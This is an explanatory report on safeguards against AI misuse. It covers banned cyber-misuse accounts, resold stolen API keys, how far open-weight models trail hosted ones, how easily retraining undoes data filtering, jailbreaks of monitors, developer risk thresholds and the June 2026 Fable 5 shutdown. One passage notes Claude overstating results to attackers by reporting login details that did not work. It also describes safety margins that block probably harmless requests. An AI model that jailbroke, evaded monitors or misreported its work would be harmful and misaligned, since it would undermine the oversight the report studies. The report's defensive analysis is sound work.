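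In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage, rather than dividing the accounts into states, gangs and amateurs. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

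Two-thirds of the users wanted help writing malware. Only 6.5 percent used the model to move through a network they had already broken into, but these users had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all users. Technical skill explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score (r = 0.28). The state-backed campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used no more techniques than many medium-risk users did.

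If these scores are roughly right, a company that focused on users who seemed skilled would miss many of the dangerous ones. But the scores measure how worrying an account was, not whether its attacks succeeded, and Anthropic assigned them to its own users.

### How they were caught

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company identifies misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Outsiders supplied some of the leads. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to investigate a Russian operation that planted articles in African news outlets. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking propagandist at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from a project that tracks the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization.

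Such tips are more likely for propaganda than for most other misuse, because propagandists have to publish their work. Many influence operations also achieved very little. Most of the influence content that Anthropic found attracted few or no real readers, and OpenAI describes similarly small audiences on social media, although some operations got articles into regional news outlets. Counting influence operations would therefore exaggerate their harm.

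Fraud can be hard to recognize from the conversation alone. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and did not reveal that the studio was deceiving people for money. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. Anthropic says it often stops accounts like these by detecting broader signs of account abuse, which do not depend on what the user asks for.

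### Open models and resold access

The studio got its access to Claude through resellers, as many other attackers now do. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency said that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

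These attacks are much less advanced than the simulated attack in which OpenAI's newest models did original security research. Safeguards may be keeping attackers from using the strongest models, or attackers may not need new techniques because so many organizations leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Unlike an open-weight model, a model reached through a reseller still runs on the AI company's computers with its safeguards in place. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a code the company uses to identify and charge the customer. Criminals steal exposed keys and sell them to resellers, who switch to new ones as the old ones stop working. Whoever uses a stolen key avoids identity checks, while the company bills the key's innocent owner and records the activity under that customer's account.

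Resale therefore weakens the safeguards meant to make repeated attempts expensive. In the earlier calculation about retries, an attacker had to open 100 accounts at $20 each. A reseller can spread the cost of replacing banned accounts across its customers, so each pays much less. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor looking for a single harmful project would first have to separate each customer's messages.

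Classifiers do not have this problem, because they check the content of a request regardless of who pays for it. Anthropic describes a researcher in an unsupported region who disguised their location and planned work on making an avian virus spread more easily between mammals. Its classifiers blocked such requests on the stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks using weaker ones, which Anthropic believes provided mostly clerical help.

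The classifiers also let a lot through. In about an hour, one of the reseller's customers used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The research aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block it. Two other researchers redesigned toxins with little interference. Anthropic says this was by design, because its biology classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to judge what experts intend with new compounds. It concludes that only trusted access can make the strongest biology capabilities safe to offer.

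Buying resold access is risky for the buyer too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details. A novice is probably more likely than an expert to fall for this, so fraud among criminals also makes misuse slightly harder.

Determined attackers also want access to unreleased models. After stealing keys from one AI company, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty others in four days. The criminal hoped to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, but every attempt to reach it failed.

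### Two people acting alone

The Las Vegas bomber, a serving soldier in the US special forces, asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks laws. OpenAI said that the model had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if its account is accurate, ChatGPT gave him little that he could not have found with a search engine, and a stricter refusal would probably not have stopped him.

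In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, used Claude to attack European political parties, news organizations and think tanks, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including records of people's political opinions. They also built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the movement they opposed, using tens of millions of rows of mostly stolen data.

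The hacktivist was a determined adversary working alone. They had enough skill to build their own tools for finding keys, but Anthropic judges that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. CyberScoop (2026) summarized the company's findings as AI having removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. That claim goes further than the cases can support, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. A lone hacker who broke into 14 organizations was much more likely to be included than one who spent the same month using Claude and failed to break into any.

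### The attackers who do not appear

Companies publish only a small part of the misuse they find. Anthropic's 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned for cyber misuse during the year. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because investigators had enough detail about what the users did. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month.

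Impulsive users rarely appear in case reports, because someone who leaves after two refusals gives an investigator little to describe. The most careful attackers are also missing, because they may divide their work among several accounts and models, do the incriminating parts on an open-weight model, or ask only questions that would suit an ordinary job. The users most likely to appear, like the scammer who asked for tax advice, are persistent enough to leave a long record and careless enough to get noticed.

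This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose there are 100 criminal groups and 10 state-backed teams. A company that catches 60 percent of the criminal groups but only 10 percent of the state teams would report 60 criminal groups and one state team, making criminal groups look 60 times as common when they are only 10 times as common. If the company then investigated state teams more thoroughly and caught half of them, it would next report five state teams instead of one, even if the real number had not changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise in risk scores.

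The weak correlation between skill and risk may have a similar cause. If the most skilled attackers mostly avoid bans, the banned accounts cover a narrower range of skill than attackers as a whole, which tends to make any correlation with skill look weaker.

Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable or Mythos models during the period, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing what attackers can do. Fable 5 had been on public sale only since June 2026, so the finding covers about three months of public use. It also depends on Anthropic's ability to recognize misuse. The number of cases found can depend heavily on where investigators look. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, although most were ordinary civilian science.

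Tips from outsiders could help a company estimate how much misuse it misses. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a company finds 40 operations by itself, outsiders independently find 20, and five are on both lists. The company has caught a quarter of the operations that outsiders found, so if it catches a quarter of all operations, there are about 160 and it has missed 120. The estimate would probably be too low, because an attacker careful enough to stay off one list is likely to stay off the other.

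## Whether determined attackers make these safeguards irrelevant to catastrophe

If the attackers who escape notice are also the only ones capable of mass killing, it may hardly matter how many casual users an AI company stops. A catastrophe here means something like an epidemic or an attack on essential services that kills thousands of people or does billions of dollars of damage. The argument that safeguards do nothing to prevent one has two premises and a conclusion:

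1. Only a few skilled and persistent people or groups could use AI to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those people can get past a model's safeguards or use another model.
3. Safeguards that stop only casual users therefore do not lower the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on two questionable assumptions: that AI does not increase the number of people with enough skill, and that a safeguard has no effect on people it fails to stop.

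### Rescorla's version

Rescorla concluded in July 2026 that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. Companies can make jailbreaks harder to find on models they host, but Rescorla expects attackers and defenders to keep outdoing each other for at least the near future. Anyone a hosted model refuses can also turn to an open-weight model, whose safeguards would have to withstand every technique people invent after its release.

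The paper therefore turns to limiting the damage downstream. For chemical and biological weapons, this means restricting materials, watching for people who try to get them, detecting orders for dangerous synthetic agents, and relying on ordinary police and intelligence work. For cyberattacks, Rescorla would start with hospitals, transport, power and water, and with widely used open-source software that no large company supports.

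Rescorla still calls safeguards on hosted models modestly effective. A safeguard that cannot stop every sophisticated attacker may stop some, and the case for downstream defenses holds even if it does.

How much safeguards matter also depends on whether lack of knowledge is attackers' main obstacle. Rescorla mentions an experiment in which two people with physics doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Nuclear material is much harder to get than a design, so an AI model that refuses to explain the design prevents little. Many materials for chemical and biological weapons are easy to obtain, but the laboratory work is difficult, so AI could help attackers more with these weapons.

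### The anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax bacteria to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the bacteria came from.

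If the FBI was right about Ivins, AI safeguards would have made no difference. He already had the knowledge, the laboratory and the bacteria, and he would have passed any identity check for trusted access to a biology model. The case supports the premise that skilled people are the ones to fear. But very few people with that training and access want to kill.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, wanted to kill and had much more money than a lone scientist. It had thousands of members and an estimated wealth of hundreds of millions of dollars. In the first half of the 1990s, it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with either. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a vaccine strain that is almost harmless to people. The sect was more successful with chemical weapons, and its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994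 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

Aum would rank with the well-resourced terrorist organizations on RAND's scale, but in biology it was closer to a persistent novice. It tried for years to make a working biological weapon and failed. Skilled people seem to be the only serious danger partly because groups without the necessary skill have tried and failed. A model that supplied the missing skill could help such groups succeed.

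Nobody can say how much a current model would have helped Aum. The sect had no one who could recognize why its attempts were failing, and AISI has found that models beat experts at diagnosing failed experiments. But AI made little difference to novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, and good advice might not have overcome the sect's haste and secrecy.

An invented example shows why the amount of help matters. Suppose that ten experts and 1,000 persistent novices try to start an epidemic over a long period. AI doesn't help the experts, but it raises each novice's chance of success from 0.01 percent to 0.5 percent. A safeguard keeps 60 percent of the novices from getting this help and stops none of the experts.

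| Expected successes | Experts | Novices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| AI without safeguards | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| AI with the safeguard | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Before AI, experts account for nearly all of the risk, as the argument assumes. With AI, the safeguard prevents almost half of the catastrophes without stopping any experts. But if AI raised a novice's chance only to 0.02 percent, the same safeguard would prevent about 5 percent of catastrophes.

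### The espionage campaign of 2025

A determined group can get past the safeguards on a leading model, as a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

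The safeguards did not prevent these intrusions, but they partly worked. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts, warned the affected organizations and informed the authorities. An organization that learns of an intrusion can remove the intruder and change its passwords. Claude had also made the attackers' work harder by overstating its findings, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

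The group could have used an open-weight model, which no company would have monitored. It presumably risked detection because Claude was better. AISI found that the open models of 2025 were six to ten months behind in cybersecurity. That reason is getting weaker as open models improve. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects more campaigns of this kind now that attackers can run better open models privately and without safeguards. With no company monitoring the model, only the victims would be in a position to notice such a campaign.

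### How far behind open-weight models are

What an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far it trails the best hosted ones. Researchers usually express the gap in time, by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability, and the research group Epoch AI has calculated an average for the best open models since January 2026. Two estimates cover cybersecurity alone: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

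| Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall in December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | Raschka |
| General | Average for the best since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

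The gap grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A gap of a few months between models can make a large difference in what an attacker can do. AISI tested GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and it stalled after about 11 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview had completed that kind of attack in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

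Switching to an open model does not necessarily cost more. At advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models closest to GLM-5.2 in ability, $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the institute.

No similar measurement seems to exist for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields.

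### Removing dangerous knowledge from open models

A company cannot ban someone who has downloaded its model, so developers of open-weight models have tried to build protection into the model itself. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from AISI and several universities tested this method on models that learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

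In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filtering weakened the models mainly on viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, and there was almost no loss for some other virus families.

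When the researchers tried to remove the protection, further training restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the computing cost no more than about $80 and amounted to well under 1 percent of what was used to train the model originally. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may hold up better on larger models, but even Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, with less than $1,000, could afford $80. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, by a separate group, also found that further training could sometimes restore the excluded knowledge quickly.

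An attacker needs suitable data and some skill in machine learning as well as money. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore describes filtering as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove these safeguards. Safeguards on hosted models therefore also need to make those models refuse such requests.

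Filtering a protein model is probably least effective against the people most able to misuse it. A novice would struggle to use its predictions at all, while an expert team could retrain the model or find someone who can. The tests also measured predictions about proteins, not whether anyone could make a more dangerous virus.

For language models, filtering the training data lasts longer than refusal training, but it may still be cheap to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without certain biology texts resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much training costs less than $100, though fully restoring the knowledge might cost more because the models were still resisting at that point.

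### Switching to the weakest hosted model

Someone without the hardware for an open-weight model can look for a hosted one with weak safeguards, and FAR.AI found that some leading models cost at least 68 times as much to break as others. This puts a limit on what a strict company can achieve alone. In terms of the earlier model of expected harm, where *a* is the number of attempts and *D* the damage from a success:

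```
Most harm a safeguard can prevent = a · D · (p_strict − p_other)
```

Here *p_strict* is an attacker's chance of success with the strict company's model if it had no safeguards, and *p_other* is their chance with the best other tool they can get to work. If *p_strict* is 6 percent and *p_other* is 5 percent, a perfect safeguard prevents one success per 100 attempts. If *p_other* is only 2 percent, it prevents four.

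The difference can be large. For example, Anthropic believes that the researcher its classifiers blocked from working on a virus got mostly clerical help from weaker models.

Attackers could also turn to specialized biology tools, few of which have safeguards. In Epoch AI's data on biological AI, 95 percent of the leading language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of other biological AI models. These tools mostly design or analyze proteins and small molecules, so they are more useful to a trained scientist than to someone who needs coaching through laboratory work.

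### What a few months are worth

A safeguard on a hosted model delays attackers by a few months, until an open-weight model catches up. Some people think this delay is worth very little. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discussed a June warning from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren interpreted the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands.

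Defenders have used the time to find vulnerabilities, however. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla, which had early access, found 271 in its Firefox browser. Rescorla expects most software makers to have a harder time, because attackers with similar tools will often find the same flaws before a repair is ready.

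The head start lasted about five months. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits without human help. Z.ai first offered it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but within weeks anyone could download it. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison.

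GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own results, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on one test of finding known vulnerabilities, but Barry's broader index puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. In August, that lag would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the fix. If defenders started with 10,000 flaws and fixed half of the remaining ones every three months, about 4,000 would still be open after a four-month head start and about 2,000 after a seven-month one, and an attacker may need only one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use about $1,000 of computing to exploit Firefox flaws after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. Defenders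 therefore gain more from a delay if they also distribute fixes faster.

Few biological defenses can improve much in six months, but a delay of that length still prevents the attacks that would have happened during it. If AI coaching raised the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker as much as in Righetti's central estimates, delaying that coaching by six months would avoid a roughly 0.4 percent chance of such an epidemic. That could justify considerable inconvenience, but the benefit comes only once unless safeguards also delay access to the next, stronger model.

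### Catching people who get through

A safeguard that fails to block a request may still expose the person who made it. This matters most when a harmful project takes many requests, because the attacker has to avoid detection every time.

Suppose a monitor has a 3 percent chance of catching each harmful request. By the same formula as for retries, the company would have a 95 percent chance of catching an attacker who needs 100 answers, but a 26 percent chance if the attacker needs ten and a 9 percent chance if the attacker needs three.

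Catching one request is enough only if the consequences for the attacker last. A company that has checked a user's identity can ban the person, not just the account, and go to the police. Companies could therefore put their strongest biology abilities in a separate service that checks identities and has people review the most suspicious requests. At a million requests a day, reviewing one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 reviews a day, which a modest team could manage. At OpenAI's reported 2 billion queries a day, the same share would mean 2 million reviews a day.

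The more attackers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will succeed undetected. If 200 people each tried to get 100 answers, about ten would get them without triggering the monitor. A company that discovers several serious attempts in a short time should therefore assume that it has missed others, and either review many more requests or suspend the service.

Monitors are AI models too, and attackers can learn to fool them. The formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection, but an attacker whose jailbreak works on the monitor may avoid detection every time. If one attacker in five had such a jailbreak, the company could catch at most 80 percent of attackers, however many requests they made. AISI's automated attack on the classifiers of two leading companies shows this is a realistic worry. More capable models could also reduce the number of answers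 an attacker needs. If a model could design a weapon that no human expert could, three good answers might be enough, and the company would have to block almost every harmful request.

Identity checks and bans can make up for imperfect filters when the attacker needs extended coaching, but not when a few answers are enough. They also work only if somebody acts on the warning signs. When Aum released anthrax from its building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbors complained about the smell and officials took samples, but nobody identified the bacteria until years later.

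### When the argument holds for biology

For biology, the argument is mostly right about insiders like Ivins, who need little help and would pass an identity check, and about state programs, whose experts can retrain an open model. Withholding the strongest models may still slow state programs but is unlikely to stop them.

The argument is wrong about groups like Aum and about lone persistent novices if AI can supply the skill they lack, if they need many answers to get it, and if no open-weight model would help them as much. The 2025 laboratory trial gives little reason to think that models of that time could supply the skill, but current models are considerably stronger and no public trial has tested them in the same way. It is plausible that these people would need many answers, since novices run into new problems for weeks. The biggest doubt is whether open-weight models would help them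 as much. If those models trail hosted ones in biology by about as much as they do in general ability, a safeguard on a hosted model keeps any particular ability from these people for only a few months.

Safeguards on hosted biology models are therefore worth having as long as the best open model cannot guide a novice through building a working biological weapon. Once an open model can do this, nearly anyone patient enough to use it will be able to get around those safeguards, and prevention will depend on the controls on materials and synthesis that Rescorla recommends.

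### When the argument holds for cyberattack

In cybersecurity, the premise that only skilled groups are dangerous has become much weaker. A model that can compromise a hardened test network for $168 could make an unskilled person dangerous, so keeping unskilled people from using it may well prevent a catastrophe. But the premise that attackers can get help elsewhere is stronger than in biology. Open models are cheap to run and can already build complete exploits, and British officials report that attackers are using them.

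The argument therefore fails while only hosted models have a dangerous ability, but largely holds once an open model has it too. State-backed teams are a partial exception before then because they have their own skilled people. Safeguards may slow them somewhat and, as in the 2025 campaign, sometimes expose them.

How much risk remains when the open model arrives depends on what defenders have repaired by then. A browser maker that can update hundreds of millions of computers within weeks gains a lot from a six-month head start, but a hospital that takes a year to install the same repairs will still be exposed when the six months are over.

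## How developers set the strength of safeguards

An AI company decides which attackers its safeguards should stop and how many honest users it will block to stop them, though it can't control how quickly a hospital installs fixes or when a rival publishes a strong open-weight model. The leading developers make part of this decision in advance, in published frameworks. These contain thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company gives it stronger protection. Most misuse thresholds describe the kind of person the model could help.

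### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three tiers of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can run the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. These tiers closely match the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older set of safety rules.

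Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons, but the one for new weapons is based on a team of attackers. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and wants a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people.

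| Company | Attacker | Weapon | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novice with a basic technical background | Known | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Expert | New | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Known | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, red teams, bug bounties, and security against theft |
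| Anthropic | Well-resourced team | New | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |

The Google DeepMind policy that Zhang quotes describes the expected attackers by their resources (low to medium) rather than their training. Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, who has less than $1,000, fits this description but has too much training to be a novice and far too little money to be Anthropic's well-resourced team. Safeguards meant for novices would still apply to the microbiologist's requests, but they may work less well because the microbiologist can phrase those requests like a professional.

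None of these thresholds is about casual adversaries. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so the adversary it describes is a persistent novice. Anthropic accepted that its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. It asked whether its safeguards put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon, and set no numerical target because it did not think anyone could estimate the risk with confidence. That standard is easier to meet than the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which has to show that expected harm is below a stated level.

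OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if an open-weight model already gives the same help. A moving baseline would be worse, though a fixed one may look too strict. If every company compared its new model with a rival's latest one, each release would seem to add very little, and the total risk could grow enormously without any model crossing a threshold.

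The thresholds are vague about how many people a model has to help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI enabled perhaps two more novices in every hundred to complete the central tasks, so whether a model meets the threshold could depend on which proportion is meant. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model is over a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as if it were.

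Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone. For new weapons, it thinks safeguards should make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. On its own, it promises to extend protections at least as strong as those for known weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be commitments that Anthropic made regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful companies paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a fair description of a weakest-link problem, but the change means that Anthropic does not promise to keep out the team described in its higher threshold.

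For cyberattacks, OpenAI's Tier 2 concerns substantial help to small organizations. The definition of Tier 3 doesn't include an attacker. A model reaches that tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Leaving out the attacker makes sense if the model supplies the skill, as in the Zero Energy test.

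GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level and had paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra was over the threshold, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also revising its safety rules.

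### A thousand honest users for every attacker

Once a company has decided whom to stop, it has to find them among its users. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is malicious. A detector catches 95 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These detection rates are invented, and probably better than a real detector would achieve.

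| | Attackers | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,140 | 1.2 million |
| Still flagged after a second check | 1,026 | 12,000 |

The detector finds nearly all the attackers, but it also flags more than 1,000 honest users for each one. If the company banned everyone flagged, it would close the accounts of 1.2 million innocent people in a week. If it instead had someone review each case for ten minutes, it would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers.

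A small automatic obstacle is much easier to justify. The system might send the flagged request to a weaker model, refuse a wider range of requests for a while, or ask the user to confirm what they are doing. If this delays each of the 1.2 million honest users by one minute, they lose 20,000 hours in total, but the delay is trivial for each person. The obstacle may stop a casual adversary, and a determined one who keeps trying gives the company more evidence.

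The last row of the table shows what a company can do with that evidence. Suppose a slower, more expensive check of each flagged user's history keeps 90 percent of the attackers and clears 99 percent of the honest users. About 13,000 people remain flagged, and one in 13 is an attacker. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 54 people, who could reserve bans and calls to the police for the cases that still looked serious. The company would miss 174 of the 1,200 attackers.

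The second check would probably do worse than this in practice. Many of the honest users who trip the detector will be virologists, security engineers and others whose work resembles an attacker's. The detector may also flag the same people every week, and an obstacle that delays most users by one minute a year could delay a virologist by an hour a day.

OpenAI uses a version of this approach with Astra. For accounts that seem higher-risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests, and OpenAI says its monitors process more of the conversation. The company trained this adjustable boundary into the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). An honest user wrongly placed in the higher-risk group loses some help but keeps the account. OpenAI still expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

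### Fable 5's safety margin

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to make many mistakes of one kind in order to make fewer of the other. On June 9, 2026, it released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

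Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in, turning flaws into exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
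| Benign | Debugging, installing repairs, studying how malware works | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the third category. It uses the term "safety margin" for requests that it blocks even though it thinks they are probably harmless, and it made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's. A jailbreak that gets an attacker slightly past the classifiers will usually reach something in the margin, such as a flaw that another model could have found, rather than the abilities that Anthropic most wants to protect.

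Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, made this wide margin less of a burden on honest users. A programmer whose request was blocked still got an answer, though of the weaker model's quality, and an attacker got nothing they couldn't have got by using the weaker model directly. Many users disliked the arrangement anyway. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and security would go to an older model.

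### The shutdown of June 2026

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. Anthropic had told the US government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

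Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos but did not explain the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

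Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried Amazon's examples on other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

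Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but at least one outsider broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

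An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were not as capable as Mythos. On this view, any hole in Fable 5's safeguards was alarming because of the capabilities they protected. Anthropic instead judged the jailbreak by what it had produced. That is the better way to estimate the harm from one jailbreak, but officials had some reason to worry that a hole found within days would not be the only one.

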